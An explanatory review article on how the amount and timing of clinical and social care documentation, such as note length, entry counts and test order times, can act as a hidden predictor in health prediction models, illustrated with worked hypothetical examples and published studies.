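# Record Length as a Hidden Predictor in Clinical and Social Care Prediction Models

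## What record volume is and how it gets into a prediction model

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses a person's records to estimate their chance of a health or care outcome, such as death in hospital or a move to a care home. Record volume is the amount that staff and equipment record about that person in a stated period, measured in words, sentences, notes, entries, tests or contacts. Staff tend to write more about people who are sicker, who worry them more or who have been in care longer, so record volume can predict an outcome regardless of what the notes contain. Some models include volume as a declared input. In many others, it enters through the calculations, and the developers may not know this.

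A published formula shows how this can happen. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBERT*, trained a language model to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would be back within 30 days. The model accepts only a limited length of text at a time, so the notes go in as chunks and each chunk gets its own probability of readmission. The patient's score then combines the highest of these probabilities with their mean, where n is the number of chunks:

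score = (highest + mean × n/2) / (1 + n/2)

One invented patient's record has four chunks, with a highest probability of 0.80 and a mean of 0.30, which gives a score of 0.47. A second invented patient's record has the same four chunks twice because staff copied old text forward. The highest probability and the mean stay the same, but the score drops to 0.40 only because n rises from 4 to 8.

Huang and colleagues deliberately made the longer record score lower. The more chunks a record has, the more likely one of them is to produce a high probability by chance, so the formula gives more weight to the mean as n grows. Other designs raise the score of a long record.

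### What the records hold

MIMIC-IV is a widely used research copy of records from a Boston hospital. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its contents. The structured part holds diagnosis codes, laboratory results, prescriptions, orders and moves between wards. Other tables hold what intensive care staff chart at the bedside, such as vital signs and infusions. The free text consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports.

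Bedside entries carry two time stamps, one for when the measurement applies and one for when staff validated it. If a nurse validates a noon reading at two o'clock, a model that runs at noon cannot use it, but a count of entries based on the first time stamp will include it.

*Understanding patterns of loneliness in older long-term care users* (Rickman, Fernandez and Malley, 2025) used the social care records of 3,046 older people in one London borough. Social workers and other care staff fill in an assessment form, a snapshot of needs with structured fields and text, and then keep case notes on emails, phone calls, home visits and managers' decisions. The median person had 27,330 words on file, with a range of 6 to 408,404. The 50 people with the most text had as many words between them as the 850 with the least.

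### How developers train a model on them

A supervised model learns from past cases whose outcome is known. Developers choose a prediction time, say the end of the second day in hospital, gather what each record held by then, and label it: 1 if the outcome followed, 0 if it did not. They turn each record into numbers, called features. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's weights until the predicted risks match the labels as closely as possible, and the developers then test the model on cases they kept out of training. Huang and colleagues had 2,963 positive and 42,358 negative labels, and in each of five runs they held back a tenth of the data for the final test.

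This procedure does not separate what staff wrote from how much they wrote. If longer records are associated with the outcome in the training data, weights that respond to length reduce the error, so the fitted model keeps them. Testing on records from the same hospital will not reveal this, because the association holds there too.

### Measures of record volume, and why they do not convert

Researchers measure record volume by counting characters, words, sentences, tokens (words or fragments of words, or coded medical events), notes, chart entries, tests, or contacts such as visits and calls. Each count can be a total or a rate per day. A total partly measures length of stay, because someone who stays twice as long will have about twice as many entries if staff record at the same pace.

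Notes vary widely in length. In the London data, a case note averages about 77 words and an assessment form about 1,765. *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) covers 12 categories of notes from two hospitals. Laboratory and radiology notes are the longest on average, while triage and vital-sign notes are consistently short. A patient with ten vital-sign notes can therefore have more notes but fewer words than a patient with one long radiology report.

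The same patient's chart can give different entry counts, depending on how the database stores entries and which ones researchers include. In MIMIC-IV, a 200 mg dose of a drug that comes in 100 mg units produces three rows in the detailed medication table, one for the administration and one for each unit the nurse scans, so a row count partly reflects packaging. *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines "documentation density" in heart attack patients as nursing entries per day over the first 48 hours or until an adverse outcome, discharge or death, whichever came first. The count included assessments, vital signs, pain records and fluid balance, but excluded medication records, billing items, order acknowledgements and duplicates.

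Word and character counts include much text that is not new. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of every character in the daily notes of one intensive care unit. Notes by resident doctors had a median length of 10,690 characters. Half of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the doctors had typed or dictated only 16%, so a typical note would contain roughly 1,700 characters of new writing.

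Length also varies with documentation practice, meaning the habits, rules, templates and software that affect how much staff write, regardless of the person's condition. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* covers 1,412 notes on patients with known or suspected heart artery disease. Notes were longer at one site than at two others, although the share of artery-opening procedures that met the criteria for being complex was similar at every site (21.5% to 22.2%).

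### Informative presence and informative observation

Two terms describe how the existence of data can itself carry information. Informative presence means that whether a person or item appears in the record at all is related to the person's health. Informative observation means that the timing and frequency of recording are related to it. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews the methods for handling both and treats informative observation as the extension of informative presence over time.

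Sisk and colleagues illustrate informative presence with two patients. One has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, and the other has none because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to measure it. They illustrate informative observation with two intensive care patients, one of whom has far more blood glucose readings, probably because that patient's glucose was higher and less stable. They distinguish these absent measurements, which nobody intended to collect, from ordinary missing data, where somebody meant to take a measurement but it did not get into the file.

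This pattern appears in real records. C-reactive protein is a blood marker that doctors usually order only when they suspect inflammation. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) reports that 26.2% of 97,210 participants had at least one result for it. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) used the records of 707 patients from one hospital. All of them had a blood pressure reading, but more than 99% had no C-reactive protein result.

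Record volume, such as a count of tests or notes, reflects both clinicians' judgement about the patient and local documentation practice. The count alone does not show how much each contributed.

### Routes into a model

The open routes are those where a developer enters volume as a variable and says so. Sisk and colleagues write the general form as

log-odds of the outcome = β0 + β1X + β2Z + γQ

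where X and Z are ordinary predictors, Q is a count such as the number of times staff measured something, and γ is the weight on that count. Note length can serve as Q. In *Using artificial intelligence to develop a measure of orthopaedic treatment success*, notes on fracture patients whose treatment had succeeded averaged 4,673 characters, against 5,291 where it had failed, so a length variable would carry some signal there. The number of notes can serve too. Rickman and colleagues put a variable named "notes" into their model of who attends a day centre, although what it counts is sentences. They wanted to be sure that their loneliness measure was not just picking out people with more text. The number of visits appears in the LACE index, a common score for the risk of readmission, whose components in *Utility of the LACE index to assess risk of mortality and readmission* include emergency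 department visits in the previous six months.

Record volume can also enter a model in less obvious ways, most simply through raw word counts. One of the comparison models used by Huang and colleagues was a logistic regression on the counts of the 5,000 most frequent words. If staff paste the same note in twice, every count doubles, and so does the counts' contribution to the log-odds. With a baseline log-odds of −3 and an original contribution of +1 from the words, the duplicate raises the predicted risk from 12% to 27%. Dividing the counts by the length of the text removes this particular effect.

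An any-mention feature is a yes-or-no variable that is positive if at least one sentence or note in the record is flagged. *Loneliness as a Risk Factor for Time to Care Home Entry* (Rickman, Fernandez and Malley, 2025) treated a person as lonely if a language model flagged at least one sentence in the assessment form and at least one in the case notes. Each extra sentence adds another chance of a false flag. If a classifier wrongly flags one sentence in a thousand, independently, someone with 500 sentences, none of them about loneliness, has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, and someone with 1,000 has a 63% chance. False flags on this subject are fairly common. In *Social Determinants of Health Documentation in Structured and Unstructured Clinical Data*, a text-search rule identified 313 patients with diabetes as socially isolated, and a manual review confirmed 197. Rickman and colleagues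 recognised the problem and controlled for the number of case note sentences.

Sums and maxima over notes work in a similar way. If a model gives each note a risk of 0.1 and adds them up, ten notes total 1 and twenty total 2. A maximum can only stay the same or rise as notes accumulate, and Huang and colleagues designed their formula to dampen this effect.

Many neural networks need inputs of a fixed size, so developers pad short records and truncate long ones. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020), in *ISeeU2*, predicted deaths in intensive care from nursing notes and set the size at 500 words. They added zeros to the front of shorter texts, so the number of zeros reveals the length, and they found signs that their network used it. Truncation hides how far a record runs past the limit, but it also removes content, leaving only a tenth of a 5,000-word record. The developer chooses which part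 to keep. *ISeeU2* keeps the end, while *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021) includes a trial of keeping the first 512 tokens. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length*, found that the most predictive passages sit in different places in nursing notes and discharge notes, so the same cut can remove more predictive text from one type of note than from the other.

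Missing-value indicators are variables that equal 1 when a result is absent. In an example from Sisk and colleagues, a model that predicts death in intensive care gets an extra input showing whether staff tested bilirubin, a marker of liver function. One such indicator is the simplest form of informative presence, and thirty together amount to a rough count of how much testing was done. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, warns that the indicators' usefulness depends on test-ordering habits staying the same, and that those habits may change once clinicians know which variables the model uses.

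The last route is sequence length, which applies to newer models that treat a whole record as a string of coded events. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 338 tokens per patient in MIMIC-IV. Lengths varied by several orders of magnitude, and recorded outcomes were more frequent in longer sequences. The paper's model handles 2,048 tokens at once, and 14.2% of patients have more than that. Volume also affects training, because a common method joins all the records end to end and samples stretches from the result. A patient with 10,000 tokens therefore supplies about a hundred times as much training material as a patient with 100.

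### Four statistics for reading the evidence

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a model that predicted adverse outcomes from ordinary clinical predictors had an AUROC of 0.71. Adding selected nursing-record measures raised it to 0.76, but this was in 438 patients at a single hospital, and the model was not tested elsewhere.

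Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should go on to have the outcome. AUROC does not measure this, because it depends only on how the model ranks people, and halving every predicted risk doesn't change the ranking. A new template that lengthens everybody's notes could therefore damage a model's calibration while barely changing its AUROC.

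The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* reports on 127,550 patients in Singapore. Among those with a LACE score of 10 or more, 18.43% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 4.87% of the rest. The odds are 0.226 and 0.051, a ratio of about 4.4, while the ratio of the risks is about 3.8. When the predictor is a count, the odds ratio applies to each additional unit. Ma and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.29 per additional nursing record per day, so in their model three additional records a day multiply the odds by about 2.1.

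A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups experience an outcome, counting only people who could still experience it. In the care home study, Rickman and colleagues followed 1,101 people for up to five years and found a hazard ratio of 1.32 for loneliness. At any given moment, people still living in the community with loneliness on record were entering care homes at a rate 32% higher than otherwise similar people. The odds ratio was 1.45. The two differ because the logistic regression behind the odds ratio treats a move after one day the same as a move after two years, and counts the 502 people who died first as not having moved. The hazard model uses the timing of moves and removes people from the comparison when they die. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that start at 1.04 for the odds ratio and 1.01 for the hazard ratio, just above 1, which would mean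 no difference.

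## How the outcome comes to shape the amount of charting

A count of words or notes can predict death only if something connects the two. The informatics researchers George Hripcsak and David Albers treat the health record as an indirect measure of a patient's health, because the process of care filters what it contains. Someone has to seek help, a clinician has to decide what to look at, and someone has to write down the result. *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* states that data from health records "actually represent our observation and actions on the patient".

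Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) draw this as a causal diagram in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. The central chain runs from the causes of a disease, through the disease, to its effects. Staff seldom record any of these directly. In a heart attack, for example, they cannot see heart muscle dying, so the record holds tracings, enzyme levels, orders and notes instead. Separate variables represent the decisions about what to observe and when, which can depend on the illness, on earlier findings and on the hospital. Record volume is the total amount of data these decisions produce.

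Four causal paths affect the length of a record. Illness leads to more care, which adds notes to the record. Staff who suspect trouble write more, sometimes before any measurement has changed. The outcome itself, or someone's recognition of it, also generates text. Finally, documentation practice changes the length of notes for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

Three terms describe the role of charting volume on each path. A confounder influences two things and so makes them appear linked. A mediator is a step through which one thing affects another. A proxy predicts an outcome only because it stands in for something else.

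### Illness

*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) measured how illness affects the amount of data in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. The study grouped patients by ASA class, the rating of general health that anaesthetists use. Patients in class 4, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as the healthy patients in class 1.

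Severity is a confounder because it both lengthens the record and raises the risk of death, so record length acts as a proxy for severity. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 200 are severely ill. Of these, 30% die, compared with 5% of the other 800. Staff write long notes for 80% of the severely ill patients and 30% of the rest.

| | Long notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 patients, 48 deaths (30%) | 40 patients, 12 deaths (30%) |
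| Not severely ill | 240 patients, 12 deaths (5%) | 560 patients, 28 deaths (5%) |
| Everyone | 400 patients, 60 deaths (15%) | 600 patients, 40 deaths (6.7%) |

Mortality is more than twice as high among patients with long notes, but note length makes no difference among the severely ill or among the other patients. The whole gap arises because 40% of patients with long notes are severely ill, compared with about 7% of those with short notes.

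A developer who knows only whether each note is long or short could build a model from this. It would give a risk of 15% to patients with long notes and 6.7% to the others. Its calibration would be perfect and its AUROC would be 0.61. (A model that knew who was severely ill would reach 0.72.)

Now the hospital brings in a template with so much standard text that every note counts as long. The patients have not changed and 100 of them still die, but the model gives everyone a risk of 15%, so it predicts 150 deaths. Its AUROC drops to 0.5 because it cannot rank people who all have the same score. Refitting the model would correct the risk to 10% for everyone but would not restore the ranking. A model that used exact word counts would lose only its calibration if the template added the same number of words to each note.

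Care can change the outcome as well as lengthen the record, which makes it a mediator between illness and death. Lasko and colleagues revisit a 1997 model of in-hospital death from pneumonia. Patients who also had asthma were more likely to survive than the others, because hospitals were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. Intensive care also produces a lot of charting, so a long record could be associated with survival among patients like these. Whether longer records are associated with death or survival depends partly on how much the extra care helps.

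Record volume can distort a study even when nobody uses it as a predictor. Researchers often keep only patients with enough data, and Rusanov and colleagues warn that this tilts the sample towards the sick. This selection can also create new associations, as *Healthcare utilization is a collider* explains. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, and selecting people by its value can make those two appear linked.

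Suppose the 1,000 patients are split evenly between two wards, with 100 severely ill patients on each. One ward has a template that makes every note long, while staff on the other write long notes only about the severely ill. A researcher who studies only the long notes will find that 20% of the patients from the template ward are severely ill, compared with 100% from the other ward, even though both wards have the same share of severely ill patients.

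### Suspicion

Clinicians often become worried about a patient before the patient's measurements change. In *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) built a warning model called CONCERN on nurses' charting at two US academic medical centres. Many of its inputs record whether a nurse took a blood pressure, added a comment, gave an as-needed drug or withheld a scheduled one. The model also considers whether these actions happened at an unusual hour. It uses some topics from nursing notes but not the vital-sign readings themselves.

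Comments on oxygen saturation were a consistently strong signal. Nurses explained that they typically write one when they are repeatedly adjusting a patient's supplemental oxygen to keep the reading normal. The recorded saturation then looks fine while the patient is getting worse, and the extra comments are the only sign of the decline.

The researchers put CONCERN into one statistical model with MEWS and NEWS, two widely used scores based on vital signs. A high CONCERN score had a hazard ratio of 6.69, compared with 1.74 for a high MEWS and 1.59 for a high NEWS. A high CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high MEWS or NEWS 6 hours before. However, the events included rapid-response calls and unplanned moves to intensive care, which staff initiate. Some of CONCERN's advantage may therefore come from predicting how nurses and doctors responded to nurses' worry.

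On this path, early illness causes concern, which leads to extra entries, so concern is a mediator and the volume of charting is a proxy for it. If other staff read the charting and act on it, it can become a mediator too, because it then affects what happens to the patient. Rossetti and colleagues note that other staff rarely look at such comments, and they designed CONCERN partly to alert them to the worry.

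Only some charting reflects a nurse's concern. In *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish entries that policy requires from those a nurse chooses to make, and they consider the voluntary ones more likely to signal concern. They also warn against judging a comment by its length, since a few words can contain the critical observation. A total word count does not separate required entries from voluntary ones, or critical comments from routine ones.

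In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined how much of a model's accuracy could come from clinicians' own decisions. They used data from 42.9 million US hospital admissions but withheld the patients' test results from the model. The model received demographic and admission details, along with the first day's billing charges, such as those for a chest X-ray, two troponin tests (for heart damage) and an aspirin. A charge for a test shows that somebody ordered it, but not the result.

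The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full record. For readmission within 30 days it was 0.71 compared with 0.77, and for a long stay 0.82 compared with 0.86. The comparison is loose because the published model came from two hospitals while the charges came from 973, and the charges often covered much less than 24 hours. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, since charges reflect treatment of obvious illnesses too, so the illness path contributes. It does show that a model can approach the accuracy of a full-record model without using any laboratory results. Sisk and colleagues also report an earlier study's finding that the timing of a blood test can predict death better than its result.

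This dependence can make a model overestimate risk. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine a doctor who orders a test because they suspect a dangerous condition. The result is normal and the doctor rules the condition out, but the model still predicts a high risk because it learned to associate the order with high risk.

### Text that the outcome generates

Label leakage occurs when information produced by the outcome, or by its recognition, reaches the model's inputs. A cardiac arrest leaves behind a resuscitation record, drug entries and notes by the people who attended. If any of these get into the inputs, the model is predicting the arrest from records that the arrest produced. Record volume that arises this way is a consequence of the outcome, so it is neither a confounder nor a mediator, and it has no value for a forecast. It will still look valuable in testing, because the test records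 contain the same leak. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* lists many forms of leakage, all of which lead researchers to overestimate performance.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how large the overestimate can be in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. Using MIMIC-IV, they predicted death in hospital from only diagnosis codes, which hospitals finalise after discharge. Three types of model had AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record. The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The researchers also reviewed 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission and found that 37 had used diagnosis codes.

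The experiment is about which codes a patient has rather than how many, but a count of codes would come from the same late source. One code, for a superficial injury to the cornea, was the 17th most important input to one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians get round to documenting minor problems when a patient is stable. If so, extra documentation can be a sign that a patient is at lower risk.

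A badly chosen time window can reveal the outcome through the number of entries alone. Lasko and colleagues describe a common design for predicting sepsis, in which records run from admission to onset for patients with sepsis and from admission to discharge for those without it. If staff make 20 entries a day about every patient, one who develops sepsis after three days has 60 entries and one who goes home well after eight days has 160, so the model learns to associate short records with sepsis.

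The bias reverses if the developer uses the entire stay for everyone and the outcome prolongs the stay. If staff make 20 entries a day for every patient, those who catch an infection in hospital and leave after 15 days have 300 entries, while those who avoid infection and leave after five days have 100. Developers can prevent both errors by fixing the prediction time and using an equally long stretch of record before it for every patient.

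Leakage through recognition is harder to rule out. The standard "no time machine" rule bars a model from using any information from after the moment of prediction. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that to avoid leakage, developers also need to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. A patient with sepsis may have a fever, a racing pulse and an obvious infection for some time before anyone enters the diagnosis. Notes from that period come before the label, so they satisfy the rule, but a warning based on them arrives after staff have recognised the sepsis.

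The difference between suspicion and leakage is a matter of degree. Notes prompted by a nurse's vague unease on Monday about a patient who collapses on Wednesday are useful for prediction. Many notes written ten minutes before the emergency call are much less useful, even though they also precede the call.

### Documentation practice

The 2026 paper by Rossetti and colleagues describes two charting rules used in US hospitals. Under charting by exception, nurses record only abnormal findings. Other hospitals also require nurses to confirm every normal finding, often with a checkbox.

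If three items in a 40-item assessment are abnormal, nurses make three entries when charting by exception and 40 when they must confirm every item. With charting by exception, the number of entries equals the number of abnormal findings, so it follows illness closely. When nurses must confirm every item, each assessment yields 40 entries whether the patient is dying or about to go home, and only the number of assessments can vary with the patient's condition.

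Software also affects how much nurses chart. Hospitals with the same vendor's system can configure it very differently, and updates can change the settings every month. Some required fields stop a nurse from continuing until they contain a value, even if the question is irrelevant to the patient. Workload affects charting too. If patient A's heart stops, the nurse may spend an hour or more in that room and never record care already given to patient B, whose record is then thinner because of patient A's illness.

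Within one hospital, variation of this kind mostly adds noise to record length, weakening whatever signal illness and suspicion have produced. In data pooled from several hospitals, it can also cause confounding. If the hospital with the wordiest template also takes the sickest patients, length will predict death across the pooled data even if staff within each hospital write the same amount about everyone. *Physician Documentation Behaviors in Electronic Health Records* (2016) raises the possibility that differences in how often individual primary care doctors document could similarly confound models for the early detection of heart failure.

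### From length to false content

Any of these paths can lengthen a record, and an any-mention feature then converts the length into apparent content. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a sentence with probability f. The chance that it correctly passes over that sentence is 1 − f. If its errors on different sentences are independent, the chance that it correctly passes over all n sentences is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one false flag is what remains:

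1 − (1 − f)^n

At f = 0.001 this is 18% for 200 sentences and 63% for 1,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. If staff copy text forward, a record of 1,000 sentences may consist of 200 different sentences that each appear five times. A classifier that treats identical sentences identically then has only 200 chances to make an error, and the figure falls back to 18%. Errors also cluster by person, for instance when one person's notes repeat a phrase that the classifier misclassifies. Clustering usually makes the figure rise more slowly with record length than the formula implies, but the figure still rises.

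Suppose the classifier looks for loneliness in the invented hospital, where short notes have 200 sentences, long notes have 1,000, and none of the 1,000 patients is lonely. By the formula, it will flag about 253 of the 400 patients with long notes and 109 of the 600 with short ones. Mortality is 12.5% among the flagged patients and 8.6% among the others, so a researcher could report loneliness as a risk factor for death even though none of the patients is lonely.

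Severity is still the confounder in this example, and it affects the flag through the length of the notes. Among patients with equally long notes, the flag is not associated with death, which is why Rickman and colleagues controlled for length.

A longer record is also more likely to include any given true fact about a patient. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* reports that young adults with recorded diabetes had used more health care than those without it, and likewise for asthma, possibly because more visits gave clinicians more chances to document a diagnosis. In the raw data, the association between asthma and diabetes was significantly stronger than in the health surveys the researchers used as a benchmark, and it shrank when they tried to account for this bias.

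### Useful for prediction, wrong as an explanation

Note length in the invented hospital helps predict death but does not explain it. Which of these facts matters depends on the purpose. Sisk and colleagues observe that researchers who estimate effects have generally treated informative recording as a nuisance to correct for. They see it as an opportunity for prediction, where accuracy matters more than the meaning of each weight. Lasko and colleagues likewise see no reason to keep the clues that experts use out of a model. A radiologist reading a film, for example, wants to know who ordered it and why.

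Mistaking such a predictor for a cause can lead to wrong conclusions. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how researchers found a 24-hour pattern in the recorded glucose levels of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock. Later work traced the pattern at least partly to more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

A proxy is also reliable only while the conditions that link it to what it stands in for hold. Sisk and colleagues say that changing measurement protocols should not be a concern when a model is used in the setting where it was developed. That condition is hard to meet for long. Lasko and colleagues define a site as a location in time as well as in space, so a hospital that changes its charting rules becomes a new site. Using the model can also cause such a change. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that clinicians who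 see an unexpectedly high score may depart from their usual care to find out why, but the model was trained on the orders of clinicians who had no score.

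## Hospital studies in which the amount or timing of data predicts outcomes

Laboratory tests make it easy to check whether the existence of data predicts an outcome, because a record stores the order, its time and its result separately. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well each predicts survival. They included 669,452 patients who had at least one encounter with either of two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and checked whether the hospitals' records listed each patient as alive in July 2009. They studied 272 tests with numeric results, each given to at least 1,000 patients during the year.

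The first analysis left out the test results. For each test, a logistic regression predicted survival from the patient's age, sex and race and from whether the patient had had the test at all. Whether a patient had the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, using a significance threshold made stricter to account for the number of comparisons. For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, tested patients were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A simple count of tests would treat a cholesterol test and a blood gas test alike, although the first was associated with higher survival and the second with lower survival.

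In a sample this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the association matters more. About a third of the patients were given a white blood cell count, and 92.9% of them survived, compared with 95.0% of the whole cohort. This implies that about 96% of untested patients survived, and that the odds ratio for death in tested patients compared with untested patients was about 1.9. Adjusting for age, sex and race reduced it to 1.45. The tested patients were older on average, and such differences explain part of the association, but much of it remains.

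### Normal results at 4 am

Agniel and colleagues then compared the result of a test with its timing. For each patient and type of test, they picked one test at random from the year and looked up the previous test of the same kind, if there was one. The result variables were the value and any flag marking it as high or low. The timing variables were the hour of the day, the day of the week and the time since the previous test.

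White cell counts behave as expected when timing is left out. Three-year survival was 94.3% for patients with a normal count, 86.7% for those with a low count and 87.9% for those with a high one. Timing can cancel this pattern or reverse it:

| Patients with a normal count | Survival | Patients with an abnormal count | Survival, low count | Survival, high count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
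| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day since the last count | 78.9% | At least a year since the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a white cell count within a day unless they think something is wrong. A patient with a normal count at 4 am therefore still belongs to a group that doctors were worried enough to test at that hour.

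The study's best-known figure is that timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of 174 tests, or 68%. This comes from the models that used two consecutive tests, and it leaves out 36 tests for which neither timing nor result improved on age, sex and race. With those included, timing was better for 56% of tests. Much of the advantage depends on knowing the gap between tests, which shows how soon doctors repeated them. The gap was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, compared with 56 for the value of the result and 47 for the hour of the day. When the models used only one test per patient, value and hour were almost level, at 106 and 104 tests out of 248, so timing was about as informative as the result.

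The finding also held for readmission within 30 days, which the timing of a test predicted better than its result for 56 of 70 tests. For most tests, a model with both timing and result did better than a model with either alone, so the result is still worth including. Agniel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the timing of diagnosis codes had relatively little predictive value, so the finding may not extend to every kind of entry.

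### Why timing predicts survival

The association is robust, but the study design cannot show what causes it. The models adjusted for age, sex and race but not for diagnosis or severity, so illness itself could explain much of the timing variables' predictive power. Early-morning tests, for example, come disproportionately from patients who are already in hospital. When Agniel and colleagues separated inpatients from other patients, this explained some but not all of the link between the hour of a test and survival. Doctors' suspicions and clinic and laboratory schedules could explain some of the rest. The body clock may also contribute for some tests, because the true level of what they measure varies over the day.

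Some of the 4 am tests may also have been ordered because the patient was in their last hours and the staff already knew it. The hospitals' data showed whether a patient was dead in July 2009 but not the date of death, so the researchers could not separate a death in August 2005 from one in 2008.

*Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* uses infection to predict whether doctors ordered a test on each day after surgery. Patients who developed infections had higher odds of having each of four tests, especially from the third day. The association was strongest for C-reactive protein on day 7, with an odds ratio of 6.06. The researchers interpret this as a sign that doctors suspected infection. By day 7, however, doctors may already have diagnosed some of the infections and ordered the test to monitor treatment, so an odds ratio for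 that day probably reflects both suspected and diagnosed infections.

Timing can matter even when the amount of data is fixed. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested versions of a model on 48 hours of intensive care data, removing measurements in different patterns but always keeping the same number. At outside hospitals, every version did worse when it lost the final 12 hours than when it lost as many measurements at random. The difference was 0.007 to 0.032 in log loss, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Versions that used observation patterns as inputs were generally the most sensitive to losing the final hours.

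### Charges without results

Kohane and Weber also took part in the study of hospital charges by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, in which models given no test results performed fairly close to models given the full record. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues separated clinician-initiated data, which a clinician's decision creates, from routine orders and direct measurements of the patient. Clinician-initiated data include non-routine test orders, prescriptions and referrals. An order for a white cell count is clinician-initiated if a doctor places it by hand in the middle of the night, but not if every patient on the ward gets the test in the morning. The result is a direct measurement in both cases.

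The charges model had roughly 100 recorded events per admission, while the published full-record model had about 216,000 data points per patient. The charges model performed nearly as well with far less data, which suggests that clinicians' actions contain much of the useful information.

However, much of this accuracy did not depend on the charges. The model also had details such as age, insurance type and the admitting doctor's specialty, and simpler models given only this kind of information captured most of the predictive signal.

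The model also had access to the volume of charges. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues turned each patient's first day into a sequence of 100 events, adding zeros at the front when there were fewer. As with the padded nursing notes in *ISeeU2*, the number of zeros shows how much happened. The study does not separate the effect of this count from that of the particular charges.

The same charge can also mean different things in different patients. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than a model trained on all admissions, despite having far fewer training cases. The researchers suggest that a clinician's reasoning is harder to infer with a general model because the same action can have many explanations.

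### Illness measured outside the record

To show that illness itself produces more data, researchers need a measure of illness that does not come from the data they are counting, so Rusanov and colleagues used ASA class, which an anaesthetist assigns after assessing the patient directly. They counted the days in the year before the anaesthetic on which a patient had any laboratory result. Compared with patients in class 1, those in class 2 had 1.47 times as many such days, those in class 3 had 3.38 times as many, and those in class 4 had 5.05 times as many (95% confidence interval 4.41 to 5.77), after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, emergency status and type of admission.

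The steady rise from class to class, even after so much adjustment, is good evidence for the illness path. But the rating is not fully independent of the record, because anaesthetists also read the record, and a fuller one gives them more chances to find a disease that raises the rating. The study also links illness only to the amount of data, and does not test whether the amount of data predicts death.

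The exceptions were about 1,800 of the 10,000 patients, who were women with uncomplicated pregnancies or living organ donors. Nearly all of them were in class 1 or 2, yet they averaged 6.5 days with laboratory results, compared with 3.4 for everyone else. Prenatal care and donor evaluation require a lot of testing whether or not the patient is ill. A model that learned from surgical patients to associate frequent testing with danger could overestimate the risk for these healthy people.

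### Nurses' comments and entries

Nurses' charting is closer to written documentation than laboratory orders are. Collins and Vawdrey (2012), in *"Reading between the lines" of flow sheet data*, studied 201 adults who had a cardiac arrest in a large urban teaching hospital. They counted the optional comments that nursing staff had attached to vital signs in the 48 hours before the arrest. The 151 patients who died before discharge averaged 2.19 comments, compared with 1.14 for the 50 who survived (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.28 to 1.82).

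Over a third of the comments recorded that staff had told a doctor or another senior clinician about the reading, and more than half described treatment. Comments on oxygen saturation were the most common. Two-thirds of these accompanied a normal reading, often noting how much extra oxygen the patient needed to maintain it. This fits the explanation nurses later gave the developers of the CONCERN warning system.

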